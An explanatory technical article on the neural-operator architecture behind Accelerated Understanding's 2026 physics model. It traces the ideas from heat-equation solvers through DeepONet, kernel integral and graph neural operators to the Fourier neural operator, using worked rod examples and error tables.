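# The neural-operator architecture of Accelerated Understanding's August 2026 physics model

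## What the company unveiled and the ideas needed to follow it

Accelerated Understanding is a San Francisco company that builds artificial intelligence for physics. Its founders, the Caltech professor Anima Anandkumar and the infrastructure engineer Benedikt Jenik, unveiled its model on 25 August 2026. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters, in *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*, that the model had handled five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt in the company's tests. The model relies on neural operators, a technique Anandkumar helped pioneer, instead of the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and most other language models.

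The ideas behind that announcement come from physics and machine learning. One example, a metal rod that is hotter in some places than others, introduces nearly all of them.

### The rod and its equation

After someone holds a flame to a one-metre iron rod near its left end, the temperature at each point changes as the heat spreads. The temperature is a field, meaning a physical quantity with a value at every point of space and time. Wind speed in the atmosphere is another. Mathematically, a field is a function, a rule that assigns an output to each input. Here the inputs are a position x and a time t, and the output u(x, t) is the temperature at that position and time. At any single moment, the field can be drawn as a curve along the length of the rod.

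Heat moves from hot to cold, and the law that governs it is a partial differential equation (PDE), an equation that relates a field's rates of change in space and time. For a rod with insulated sides it reads:

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

The left side is how fast a point is warming. The right side measures how sharply the temperature curve bends at that point, which shows whether the point is colder or hotter than its immediate neighbours. The constant α measures how readily heat spreads through the material. A point colder than its surroundings therefore warms up, and a hot peak flattens out. PDEs also describe fluids, plasmas and quantum systems (Anandkumar, 2026, *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*).

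### Why conventional solvers are slow

Most PDEs have solutions that nobody can write as a formula, so scientists compute an approximation. A computer cannot store a temperature for each of the infinitely many points in the rod, so scientists usually divide it into 100 one-centimetre pieces and record the temperature at the middle of each. This finite set of sample points is a discretization, and its fineness is the resolution. Caltech illustrates resolution with a temperature map of California. The same temperatures are represented by 4,096 values on a 64 by 64 grid, 16,384 on a 128 by 128 grid and 65,536 on a 256 by 256 grid.

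A numerical solver is a program that works out an approximate solution on such a grid. The simplest one for the rod replaces the rates of change with differences between neighbouring samples:

new uᵢ = uᵢ + α (Δt/Δx²) (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁)

Here Δx is the spacing of the points and Δt is a short step of time. The program applies the rule to all 100 points, which moves the clock forward by Δt, and repeats until a minute has gone by. The step cannot be as long as one likes. Beyond Δt = Δx²/2α the errors grow at every step and the computed temperatures soon swing wildly. For iron, with α at about 0.000023 square metres per second, the limit is a little over two seconds, so a minute takes 28 steps. Halve the spacing to five millimetres and there are twice as many points, but the limit drops to about half a second and the minute now takes some 110 steps. Twice the detail has cost eight times the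 arithmetic. (Other schemes permit longer steps, but they have to solve a set of simultaneous equations at each one.)

In three dimensions, halving the spacing doubles the number of points in each direction, which gives eight times as many in all. In weather models, the number of time steps also doubles, because the longest safe step shrinks roughly in line with the spacing, according to a course on regional climate models from NCAR (2008), the US atmospheric research centre. Xue, Droegemeier and Weber (2007) write that one such halving requires eight times the memory and sixteen times the processing power. They add that forecasters can often manage with less, because the vertical spacing in their models is already fine. Three successive halvings in all three directions would multiply the computation by about 4,000.

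Many problems need a fine grid. In *Neural Operators for Accelerating Scientific Simulations and Design*, Azizzadenesheli, Kovachki and colleagues (2023) give the example of climate models, in which even the most powerful supercomputers cannot resolve the scales at which storms and cloud turbulence act. A solver's work is also hard to reuse. If the flame moves ten centimetres to the right, the solver has to start the whole computation again, which is a serious problem for an engineer who wants to compare a thousand designs.

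### Neural networks and lists of fixed length

The alternative is to learn the answer from examples. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. In the most basic layer, called fully connected, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant. A simple nonlinear step follows, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines as the "learned numerical values inside an AI model". Training sets the parameters, and the weights change repeatedly during it, according to the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

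To train a network on the rod, an engineer might run the solver from a thousand different starting temperatures and store each start with the result one minute later. The network begins with random parameters. A training program feeds it a start, compares its output with the solver's result, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network also predicts well from new starts, provided they are similar enough to the original thousand. Each prediction then takes one pass through the layers instead of the solver's many time steps. This is faster, but the engineer has to run the solver a thousand times first.

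But what happens if the measurements change? A fully connected layer that takes 100 temperatures and returns 100 has 10,000 weights, one for every pairing of an input with an output, and 100 constants. Berner, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning*, write it as

gⱼ = Σᵢ Kⱼᵢ fᵢ + bⱼ

where the f's are the inputs, the g's the outputs, the K's the weights and the b's the constants. Now suppose that a better instrument samples the same rod at 150 points. There are no weights for inputs 101 to 150, so the network has no defined answer. Throwing away the last 50 numbers would not help, since the network would then treat the left two thirds of the rod as the whole of it. The weights belong to places in a list (the fortieth number, say) and carry no information about places on the rod.

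One workaround is to average the 150 samples down to 100, run the network, and stretch the result back out by interpolation, which fills in values between the known ones. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tried interpolation on a simulated fluid flow and found severe distortions in the small-scale motion, as one would expect, since interpolation cannot supply detail that the coarse prediction lacks. Another option is a convolutional network, a type common in image processing, which slides a small window of weights along the input and so accepts a list of any length. But the window spans a fixed number of samples, not a fixed distance. A window of three samples reaches one centimetre to either side when the rod has 100 points, and only two thirds of a centimetre when it has 150, so the network applies weights learned for one distance at another. Anandkumar's statement that standard networks assume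 "fixed-sized inputs and outputs" is therefore strictly true of fully connected layers and only loosely true of some others.

### Operators

An ordinary function such as squaring takes a number and returns a number. An operator takes a whole function and returns another function. Differentiation is a familiar one: give it the curve of a car's position over time and it returns the curve of the car's speed. The rod supplies another. Its input is the curve of temperature along the rod now, and its output is the curve of temperature along the rod in one minute:

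G: u(x, now) ↦ u(x, one minute from now)

Physical prediction fits this form because what happens at a point depends on what surrounds it. If the middle of the rod is at 50 degrees, predicting its temperature a minute later also requires the temperatures on either side and, in principle, the entire curve. For the rod, mathematicians know the operator exactly. Away from the ends, each new temperature is a weighted average of the old ones nearby, with weights that follow a bell curve. For an iron rod and an interval of one minute, the bell curve has a standard deviation of about five centimetres. This rule does not depend on the number of thermometers, because heat spreads in the same way whether someone samples the temperature at 100 points or 150. Neural operators build on weighted averages of this sort, with weights that come from training.

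Weather forecasting is the same kind of problem. The input is temperature, wind and other fields over the whole Earth, and the output is the same fields some hours later, although the records that Azizzadenesheli and colleagues cite sample them only every 25 kilometres and every hour. The input doesn't have to be an earlier state. For a rod made of several metals, one operator maps the conductivity along the rod to the temperatures at which the rod finally settles.

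A neural operator is a neural network whose layers act on functions, so that the same weights work on any sampling of the input. A computer can only store samples of a function, so the network still receives samples, but each comes with its position. A weight can then connect, for example, the point at 40 centimetres with the point at 45, wherever they fall in the list. Berner and colleagues require such a network to have a fixed number of parameters, accept any discretization, and give consistent answers across discretizations. They also require that networks of this type be able to approximate any reasonably well-behaved operator as closely as one wants.

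In the experiments Caltech describes, the same group trained neural operators on grids of 128 by 128 points and found that they stayed accurate at 64 by 64 and 256 by 256, where conventional networks generally got worse. This evidence is encouraging but fairly narrow, because the developers tested their own designs on standard fluid simulations, at half and twice the training resolution. Anandkumar compares conventional networks to images stored as pixels, which blur when enlarged, and neural operators to images stored as shapes, which stay sharp. The comparison is a little generous, because a drawing program has the exact shape on file, whereas a neural operator has to infer its function from a limited set of samples. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues themselves write that some error is to be expected at finer scales when the training data contain nothing about them.

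### Tokens, Transformers and context length

Language models read and write in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The USCC glossary splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token. Most such models are Transformers, in which each layer uses a mechanism called attention to compare tokens and mix information between them according to how relevant they are to one another. Context length is the number of units a model can take in at once. Extending it is computationally demanding because, in the standard design, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A thousand tokens make a million pairs, and a million tokens make a trillion.

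For a physics model, the natural unit is one sampled value of a field. The rod at 100 points needs a context length of only 100. A block of air with 500 points along each side, followed through 500 moments, has 62.5 billion points. Recording temperature, pressure and three components of wind at each point brings the total to more than 300 billion values. In Latent Space's interview *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*, published in the month of the launch, Anandkumar said that industrial problems call for hundreds of billions of values or even a trillion, and that for a Transformer at that scale "all of the world's compute will not be enough".

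That conclusion assumes that every sampled value is a separate token and that the network compares all of them, so her argument is very strong against the plain Transformer but considerably weaker against its variants. Berner and colleagues list alternatives that need less computation. In some variants of attention, computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input. Designers of image models also group neighbouring values into patches and treat each patch as one token, although the usual way of cutting patches ties the network to a particular grid again.

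### What the company gave up

The company's neural operator is still a neural network. It has layers, parameters and nonlinear steps, and engineers train it with the same algorithms as other networks. Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026) rightly calls it a deep learning architecture, deep learning being the general name for work with many-layered networks. The developers' own vocabulary probably adds to confusion on this point. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, including Anandkumar, regularly contrast "neural operators" with "neural networks", but by "neural networks" they mean networks whose inputs and outputs are lists of fixed size. Berner and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, more clearly describe neural operators as a generalization of neural networks.

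The company gave up the Transformer, which is one network design among many. In *Machine Learning on Function Spaces*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, Kamyar Azizzadenesheli lists it alongside convolutional networks and half a dozen others. Attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, can also be used in neural operators. Berner and colleagues show that it becomes a rule for functions once each sample is weighted by the length of rod it represents. On an evenly spaced grid, these weights are equal and cancel out, which leaves the ordinary attention formula. "Neural operator" therefore refers to a family of designs, some of which use attention, so readers can't tell from the name alone what kind of layer a given model contains.

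## 1995 to early 2020: networks that map one function to another

Mathematicians knew that neural networks could represent operators long before anyone had a practical way to train them to do so. In *Universal approximation to nonlinear operators by neural networks with arbitrary activation functions*, Chen and Chen (1995) proved that a network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous operator to any desired accuracy, provided the input functions come from a compact set.

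An operator is continuous if a slight change to the input function makes only a slight change to the output function. Heat flow in the rod is continuous, since raising the starting temperatures by a hundredth of a degree cannot raise the later ones by more than that. Compactness limits how varied the inputs can be. Roughly, a set of functions is compact if, for any tolerance, some finite list of its members comes within that tolerance of all the others. For example, the set of all temperature curves that stay between 0 and 500 degrees and never change faster than 100 degrees per centimetre is compact. A finite number of thermometers is enough to approximate these curves. If the thermometers are a millimetre apart, the temperature between two of them is never more than five degrees from the nearer reading.

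The network in the theorem has this form:

output at x ≈ Σₖ [ Σᵢ cₖᵢ σ( Σⱼ ξₖᵢⱼ u(sⱼ) + θₖᵢ ) ] σ( wₖx + ζₖ )

Here u(sⱼ) is the value of the input function at position sⱼ, x is the point at which to evaluate the output, and σ is a nonlinear function. Nearly any continuous function that is not a polynomial works for σ. The other letters are parameters. The expression in square brackets depends only on the input values, and the factor after it depends only on x.

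The theorem proves that suitable parameters exist for any accuracy, but it gives no method for finding them, no bound on how many terms the sums need and no estimate of how much data training would take. *Error estimates for DeepOnets* (2021) adds that the compactness condition excludes most cases of practical interest. For example, researchers often generate their training inputs as random curves, and if the randomness follows a bell curve, there is no upper limit on the temperature at a point. The paper removes that condition from the theorem, but it also gives a heuristic argument that, for operators in general, the network's size must grow exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. A practical method therefore depends on the operators of physics being easier to approximate than operators in general.

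### DeepONet and its fixed sensors

Lu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepONet*, turned the theorem into a working method. They kept the split between readings and place but put a deep network on each side of it. The branch network takes the readings u(s₁), …, u(sₘ) from m fixed positions, called sensors, and returns p numbers b₁, …, bₚ. The trunk network takes the place x and returns p numbers t₁(x), …, tₚ(x). The prediction multiplies them in pairs and adds up:

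output at x ≈ b₁t₁(x) + b₂t₂(x) + … + bₚtₚ(x) + b₀

As x moves along the rod, each t traces out a curve. The trunk supplies these curves, and the branch sets how much of each to add to the sum. The theorem's formula has a separate branch for every term. Since p is usually at least ten, Lu and colleagues also built a version that merges the branches into a single network with p outputs. The theorem does not require the constant b₀. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), Lu and colleagues added it because it improved results in their experiments.

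Boullé and Townsend (2023), in *A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning*, suggest that DeepONet may owe part of its performance to low-rank approximation, which works when a few basic shapes can reproduce nearly everything an operator outputs. Heat flow is a favourable case because spreading heat smooths out fine ripples. A sharp edge that may appear anywhere is much harder, since no short list of curves can reproduce it in every position. Researchers still use DeepONet, and *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026), for instance, uses it as a well-established architecture.

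DeepONet's weak point is its fixed sensor positions. It can return the temperature at any place on the rod, including places where no training example had a measurement. But its branch network is an ordinary network with an input list of fixed length, so every input function must be measured at the same m positions. A hot spot that fits between two sensors has no effect on the prediction. An engineer with 150 thermometers cannot directly use a network trained on 100 unless the old positions are among the new ones, and then the extra readings go unused, as Berner and colleagues point out. The engineer can interpolate the new measurements onto the old positions, but this loses detail.

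### From a known kernel to a learned one

In March 2020, Li, Kovachki and colleagues introduced the term "neural operator" in their paper *Neural Operator*. The group, which included Anandkumar and the Caltech mathematician Andrew Stuart, started from a formula that mathematicians already use to solve linear PDEs.

A version of the rod shows the formula at work. Suppose that someone holds both ends at zero degrees and heats the rod along its length in a steady pattern f. After a while the temperatures settle. If the length and the conductivity are both 1, the settled temperature obeys −∂²u/∂x² = f. Now let the heating act at a single point y, with a strength of one unit. The settled temperature has the shape of a tent, with its peak at y and straight sides running down to zero at the two ends. Its height at x is

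G(x, y) = ½(x + y − |x − y|) − xy

With the heat at the middle of the rod, this gives 0.25 at the middle and 0.125 halfway to either end. G is the Green's function of the problem, the response at x to a unit source at y. Because the equation is linear, the responses to separate sources simply add. Any pattern of heating is a collection of point sources, so the full solution is a sum of tents, each scaled by the heating at its peak:

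u(x) = ∫ G(x, y) f(y) dy

The integral adds up the contributions from all points y, each in proportion to the length of rod it represents. A function such as G, which gives the weight of the input at y in the output at x, is called a kernel. The bell curve used to calculate the rod's temperatures a minute later is also a kernel.

For most problems, nobody can write down the kernel, so Li and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network that takes the positions x and y and returns a weight. They trained a single layer on the one-dimensional problem above, using 2,048 random patterns of heating, and the learned kernel reproduced the tent formula. On the two-dimensional version, their method had a smaller error with about five training examples than a fully connected network had with 100. This is an unusually favorable test, because the true answer has exactly the form of the layer.

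Other questions about the same rod do not have that form. Let the heating stay fixed while the input is the conductivity along the rod. Doubling the conductivity everywhere halves the temperatures, whereas a linear operator would double them. The PDE is linear in the temperature, yet the operator from conductivity to temperature is not, and no single integral against a fixed kernel can represent it. So the group added a nonlinear step and stacked several layers. In the notation that Kovachki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Operator*, use for the full theory, with a constant b for simplicity, one kernel integral layer is

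vₜ₊₁(x) = σ( W vₜ(x) + ∫ κ(x, y) vₜ(y) dy + b )

The symbols are:

- vₜ is the function that enters the layer and vₜ₊₁ the one that leaves it. The t counts layers and has nothing to do with time. Such a function has n values at every point, much as a colour photograph has three at every pixel.
- x is the point where the layer computes its output, and y runs over all points of the domain.
- κ(x, y) is the learned kernel. For each pair of points it is an n by n table of weights, which a small neural network computes.
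- W is another n by n table of weights. It acts only on the values at x itself, so it can carry sharp local detail past the integral, which tends to blur.
- b is a list of n constants.
- σ is the nonlinear step, as before.

Before the first of these layers, a "lifting" step turns the input at each point into n values. After the last, a "projection" step turns the n values at each point into the quantity of interest. Both act on one point at a time. In the March 2020 version, all the layers shared the same parameters. The kernel also received the conductivity at x and at y. Kovachki and colleagues explain that otherwise the conductivity would enter only at the start, and its influence would fade through the layers.

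### From a table of weights to a kernel

The kernel integral is the fully connected layer carried over to functions. In the ordinary layer, gⱼ = Σᵢ Kⱼᵢ fᵢ + bⱼ, the weight Kⱼᵢ belongs to a pair of places in two lists. Replace it with the value of a function at a pair of positions, and the layer becomes

g(x) = Σᵢ κ(x, yᵢ) f(yᵢ) Δᵢ + b(x)

where the yᵢ are the positions of the samples. The weight that links a sample at 40 centimetres to an output at 45 is κ(0.45, 0.40), however many other samples there are. When the engineer moves from 100 thermometers to 150, the program evaluates the same κ at more pairs of positions.

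The new factor Δᵢ is a quadrature weight, the length of rod for which sample i stands. It turns the sum into an approximation of the integral. Take f(x) = x, which rises steadily from 0 at one end of the rod to 1 at the other, and suppose the only samples are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 as well, and their plain average is 0.325. The true integral is 0.5. The average comes out low because three of the four thermometers crowd into the cold end. The trapezoid rule gives each inner sample half the distance between its two neighbours, and each end sample half the distance to its only neighbour:

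| Position | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The plain average gets worse if someone adds 100 thermometers evenly spaced between 0 and 0.2. It drops to about 0.11, while the weighted sum stays at 0.5. Without the weights, a layer's output depends on where people put their instruments, and it has no single value to approach as they add more.

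The trapezoid rule is exact here because f is a straight line. For f(x) = x², whose integral is 1/3, the four weighted samples give 0.419 and the plain average gives 0.263, which happens to be slightly closer. With the weights, the error shrinks to zero as the samples fill in the whole rod, but it can still be large on a coarse grid.

### What counts as a neural operator

Three properties define a neural operator. The first, that it works on any discretization with consistent results, needs a precise meaning, which Berner and colleagues call discretization convergence. Take a sequence of samplings X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each of which keeps the earlier points and adds another, until every spot in the domain lies as near to a sample as one likes. Let N(f) be the output that the network's formulas define when the integrals are exact, and N(f, Xₙ) the output it computes from the samples in Xₙ.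 The network is discretization convergent if, for every compact set of input functions,

the largest value of ‖N(f, Xₙ) − N(f)‖ over all f in the set → 0 as n → ∞

The double bars measure the size of the difference between two functions. Taking the largest value means that one sufficiently fine sampling works for the whole set. Kovachki and colleagues call the same property discretization invariance. That name is a little too strong, because outputs at two resolutions still differ.

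The network's limit N(f) may be inaccurate. Kovachki and colleagues split the total error into a discretization error, which finer samples remove, and an approximation error, the distance between N(f) and the truth, which finer samples don't remove. A layer can also converge without being useful. A standard convolutional layer converges, as Berner and colleagues note, but its window of a few samples shrinks to a single point as the grid gets finer, so in the limit it can't pass information from one place to another. Defining the window as a distance on the rod solves this problem.

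The second property is that the number of parameters doesn't depend on how the functions are sampled. In the main experiments of March 2020, the kernel network had layers of 6, 512, 1,024 and 4,096 units, or about 4.7 million parameters. It needs the same number for a grid of 16 by 16 points as for one of 421 by 421. A single fully connected layer from one 421 by 421 grid to another would need 31 billion weights.

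The third property is universal approximation, which Chen and Chen proved for their network. The number of parameters stays the same however the functions are sampled, but a stricter error tolerance may well need a larger network. Kovachki and colleagues prove that networks built from kernel integral layers have this approximation property and are discretization convergent. Like the 1995 theorem, their proof does not establish how large the error is for a given number of parameters or training examples.

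They describe neural operators as "the only known class of models" that guarantees both properties. DeepONet fails their test because it reads its input at fixed sensors, and an ordinary network with interpolation at both ends fails because the network in the middle handles only a bounded number of values. The claim is true under their definitions, but it depends partly on what they call a neural operator. If DeepONet's branch takes weighted integrals of the input instead, it passes, and they then count it as a neural operator. Li and colleagues presented their network, together with one other from the same period, as to their knowledge the first practical deep learning method designed for maps between function spaces. DeepONet had appeared five months earlier, so this is true only if its fixed sensors disqualify it.

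### The graph neural operator

The network of March 2020 computes the integral on a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. Its developers called it a graph kernel network, but the usual name is now graph neural operator. Every sample point is a node, and the program links it to all nodes within a distance r. For each link, the kernel network takes the positions of both ends and the material's properties there, six numbers in two dimensions, and returns a 64 by 64 table of weights. The program multiplies the neighbour's 64 values by that table, averages the results over all neighbours, adds the pointwise term and applies the nonlinear step. It repeats this six times, so information can travel farther than r. A plain average is adequate here because the experiments used points that were evenly spaced or drawn uniformly at random. Since r is a physical distance, a finer grid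 puts more neighbours inside the same circle without shrinking it.

Li and colleagues tested it on an equation that can describe water seeping through rock or the steady temperature of a square plate. In the plate example, the plate is made of random patches, some of which conduct heat four times as well as others, and the network has to predict the temperature across the plate from the pattern of patches. A conventional solver computed the answers on a 241 by 241 grid. The errors below are relative, meaning the size of the error divided by the size of the true solution.

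With 100 training examples on a 16 by 16 grid, the network's error was 5.3% on that grid and 5.9% on both the 31 by 31 and 61 by 61 grids. The error rose more when the network moved to a coarser grid. Trained at 31 by 31, it had an error of 5.4% there and 7.9% at 16 by 16. The authors attribute this increase to missing neighbours inside the circle. Another test used only 200 random points from each grid, and the error stayed between 6.5% and 7.7% for every combination of training and test resolution from 16 to 241 points a side. On the 31 by 31 grid, increasing the number of training examples from ten to a thousand reduced the error from 9.3% to 3.5%.

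The comparison with other methods used 1,024 examples, and each method trained and ran on the same grid.

| Method | 85 × 85 | 141 × 141 | 211 × 211 | 421 × 421 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network applied to each point alone | 17.2% | 17.2% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Convolutional network | 2.5% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Compression to a few coefficients, then a network | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Reduced basis method | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
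| Graph neural operator | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.7% |

The graph neural operator keeps its accuracy as the grid gets larger, while the convolutional network loses accuracy, although that network's designers built it for a 64 by 64 grid and might have adapted it to larger ones. Two other methods are equally steady and more accurate. The better of the two, the reduced basis method, is a classical technique that builds each answer from a few typical solutions and requires knowledge of the equation. Both can give answers only on the mesh they trained on. In early 2020, then, the case for neural operators rested on flexibility, since other methods were more accurate at a fixed resolution.

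### The cost of comparing every pair

The integral needs a kernel value for every pair of points. The 421 by 421 grid has 177,241 points, which form about 31 billion pairs. With 4,096 weights per pair, the kernel network would have to produce nearly 130 trillion numbers. Linking only points within a distance r cuts this by a constant factor, but doubling the number of points still quadruples the number of links. At the five trillion values of the company's test, there would be about 25 septillion pairs (25 followed by 24 zeros), too many to use the layer in this plain form.

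Li and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling. In training, they drew a few random sets of 200 points from the grid and linked points only within each set. Four sets contain at most 160,000 pairs. Sampling adds a random error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of points, so halving it takes four times as many points and sixteen times as many pairs. They advise spending a limited number of links on a large radius and few points, but their figures only partly support this. With about 9,700 links, a radius of 0.4 and 200 points gave an error of 5.1%, while a radius of 1 and 100 points gave 5.9%. They acknowledge that sampling discards information and that this is why the method was less accurate than two rivals.

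Kernels with more structure require less computation. One option is to write κ(x, y) as a short sum of products, each a function of x times a function of y. The program can then integrate the input against each function of y once and reuse the result for every x, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of points. Kovachki and colleagues point out that this closely resembles DeepONet, except that it uses integrals over the whole input instead of sensors.

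In June 2020 the same group borrowed another idea from the fast multipole method, a classical algorithm for calculating forces among many particles. Distant points have a smoother influence than nearby ones, so a coarser grid can capture it. *Multipole Graph Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) splits the kernel by distance, using a fine grid with a small radius for short range and progressively coarser grids with larger radii for long range. This design covers the whole domain, and the amount of computation also grows only in proportion to the number of points. Later that year the group turned to the Fourier layer, which computes the integral by breaking the input function into waves.

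## Late 2020: the Fourier neural operator

The Fourier neural operator avoids comparing every pair of points by restricting the kernel. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) makes the weight between two points depend only on the difference in their positions, x − y. A program can then compute the kernel integral quickly by splitting the input function into waves. Joseph Fourier developed this mathematics two centuries ago to solve the equation for heat flow in a rod, which is still the easiest example to follow.

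### The rod as a sum of waves

Suppose the ends of the one-metre rod stay at zero degrees. Any reasonably smooth temperature curve is then a sum of waves sin(kπx), with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each multiplied by its own amplitude. The first wave is a single hump as long as the rod. The tenth has ten humps, alternately up and down, each ten centimetres wide.

These waves are useful because the heat equation does not mix them. The equation makes each point warm at a rate proportional to the bend of the curve, and the bend of sin(kπx) is −k²π² sin(kπx), the same wave times a constant. A temperature curve that starts as one such wave therefore keeps its shape while its amplitude shrinks. After a time t the amplitude has shrunk by the factor

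exp(−k²π²αt)

or simply exp(−k²π²t) in units that make α equal to 1. For the iron rod and an interval of one minute, the factors are:

| Wave number k | Width of one hump | Factor after one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 cm | 0.986 |
| 5 | 20 cm | 0.711 |
| 10 | 10 cm | 0.256 |
| 20 | 5 cm | 0.004 |

Suppose the rod's starting temperature curve is 100 sin(πx) + 10 sin(10πx), a broad hump of 100 degrees with a ripple of ten degrees on it. One minute later the curve is 98.6 sin(πx) + 2.6 sin(10πx). The hump has hardly changed, but most of the ripple has gone. The simple solver needed 28 time steps to approximate this result. Multiplying each wave once by its factor gives the exact answer, and an hour takes no more work than a minute. The factors are also the same whether the rod has 100 thermometers or 150.

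The calculation splits the curve into waves, multiplies each wave by its factor, and adds the waves up again. A Fourier layer does the same with factors learned in training. These factors are complex numbers, so they can shift a wave sideways as well as change its size. The layer needs the shift to represent a pattern that a current carries along, though not for heat on a still rod.

Learning one factor per wave amounts to learning a kernel. By the convolution theorem, integrating a function against a kernel that depends only on x − y is the same as multiplying each wave in the function by a factor set by the kernel. The bell curve that spreads heat along the rod, away from its ends, is a kernel of this type. The tent formula for the steadily heated rod is not, because the response to a heat source depends on how close the source is to an end. A single Fourier layer is therefore less general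 than the kernel integral layer of March 2020, but a stack of Fourier layers loses no generality in principle. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar, 2025) cites a proof that Fourier neural operators also have the universal approximation property. It adds that for many operators that come from PDEs, the necessary size grows much more slowly than in the exponential worst case.

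### One layer, step by step

In the 2020 design, the data go through these steps:

1. Before the first layer, the lifting step produces n values, or channels, at each point. Li and colleagues used 64 channels for one-dimensional problems and 32 for most two-dimensional ones.
2. The Fourier transform splits each channel into waves. The result is one complex amplitude for each frequency in each channel.
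3. The layer keeps the lowest frequencies and sets the rest to zero. The usual settings were 16 frequencies in one dimension and 12 in each direction in two dimensions.
4. At each remaining frequency k, the layer multiplies the list of n amplitudes by a learned n by n matrix R(k). This mixes the channels with one another but leaves the frequencies separate.
5. The inverse Fourier transform adds the waves up, which gives n values at every point again.
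6. The layer adds a pointwise linear term, W times the n values that entered the layer at that same point.
7. A nonlinear step replaces every negative number with zero.

In the notation of the kernel integral layer, with F for the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ for its inverse, steps 2 to 7 are

vₜ₊₁(x) = σ( W vₜ(x) + F⁻¹( R · F vₜ )(x) )

The network runs through four such layers, each with its own R and W, before the projection step.

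Most of the reduction in computation comes from the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that splits N samples into waves with work proportional to N log N instead of N². The 421 by 421 grid has about 31 billion pairs of points, while N log N for the same grid is about three million. The actual amount of computation is some multiple of this, since every channel needs its own transform. Every output value still depends on the whole input, because each wave runs across the whole domain. As *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) explains, an ordinary convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant points.

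The fast algorithm requires an evenly spaced grid, so it does not suit scattered thermometers or the irregular meshes that engineers fit around a car or a wing. The transform also treats the domain as though its ends met, like a rod bent into a ring, so a difference between the values at a real rod's two ends produces false ripples. Li and colleagues still got good results on problems where the ends do not meet, and they credit the pointwise steps, which do not assume that they do. A common remedy, according to Duruisseaux and colleagues, is to extend the domain with a strip of zeros and ignore that strip when measuring the error.

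### Nonlinear equations and lost detail

Multiplying waves by fixed factors solves the heat equation because that equation is linear. Burgers' equation, a simple model of a viscous fluid in one dimension, adds one nonlinear term:

∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the fluid's velocity, and the viscosity ν takes the place of α. Without the second term, this would be the equation of the rod. With it, fast fluid catches up with slow fluid ahead and the velocity curve steepens into a front. A steep front contains high frequencies that the starting curve may have lacked, and they come from the square, since

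sin²(kπx) = ½ − ½ cos(2kπx)

Squaring a wave of frequency k produces a wave of frequency 2k. More generally, Duruisseaux and colleagues show that squaring any signal with frequencies up to K gives a signal with frequencies up to 2K.

The matrices R(k) cannot create new frequencies, because they only rescale and shift waves that are already present. New frequencies have to come from the nonlinear step, which acts on the values at each point. This step is always the same crude operation, and applying it once will rarely produce the right mixture. The network therefore alternates between the two. One layer's matrices adjust the waves, the nonlinear step combines them into new ones, and the next layer's matrices adjust those. Duruisseaux and colleagues recommend starting with three to six layers. Li and colleagues also considered applying the nonlinear step directly to the amplitudes, but found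 that this works less well.

With 16 frequencies on a one-metre domain, the matrices can adjust waves down to about six centimetres long, and step 3 discards anything shorter. Some of that fine detail returns because the term W vₜ(x) carries the values at each point past the filter and the nonlinear steps generate new high frequencies. In one of the fluid experiments, Li and colleagues found that cutting the true solution off at 20 frequencies gave an error of about 2%, while a network with only 12 learned frequencies had an error of 1% or less. The network's output must therefore have contained accurate detail above its own cutoff.

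These routes give much less control over fine detail than the matrices give over broad features. Suppose a current carries a three-centimetre ripple ten centimetres along a pipe. The filter removes the ripple and the pointwise term leaves it where it was, so the linear part of a layer cannot move it. Several layers together may approximate the movement, but the design suits fields whose broad features largely determine the rest. Li and colleagues observed that the share of high frequencies falls off more slowly when the viscosity is low, and their errors were also larger at low viscosity.

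### Counting the weights

Almost all the parameters are in the matrices R(k), one for each frequency that the layer keeps. With M frequencies in each of d dimensions and n channels, one layer has

Mᵈ × n²

complex weights. For 16 frequencies per dimension and 64 channels, this gives:

| Dimensions | Frequencies kept | Complex weights per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 256 | 1.05 million |
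| 3 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 65,536 | 268 million |

Four dimensions would cover three of space and one of time. The example does not describe Accelerated Understanding's model. A complex weight consists of two ordinary numbers, but in real-valued fields such as temperature, half of the frequencies mirror the other half. The formula of Duruisseaux and colleagues counts both halves among the M frequencies, so the total in ordinary numbers is also about 268 million. The pointwise matrix W adds only 4,096.

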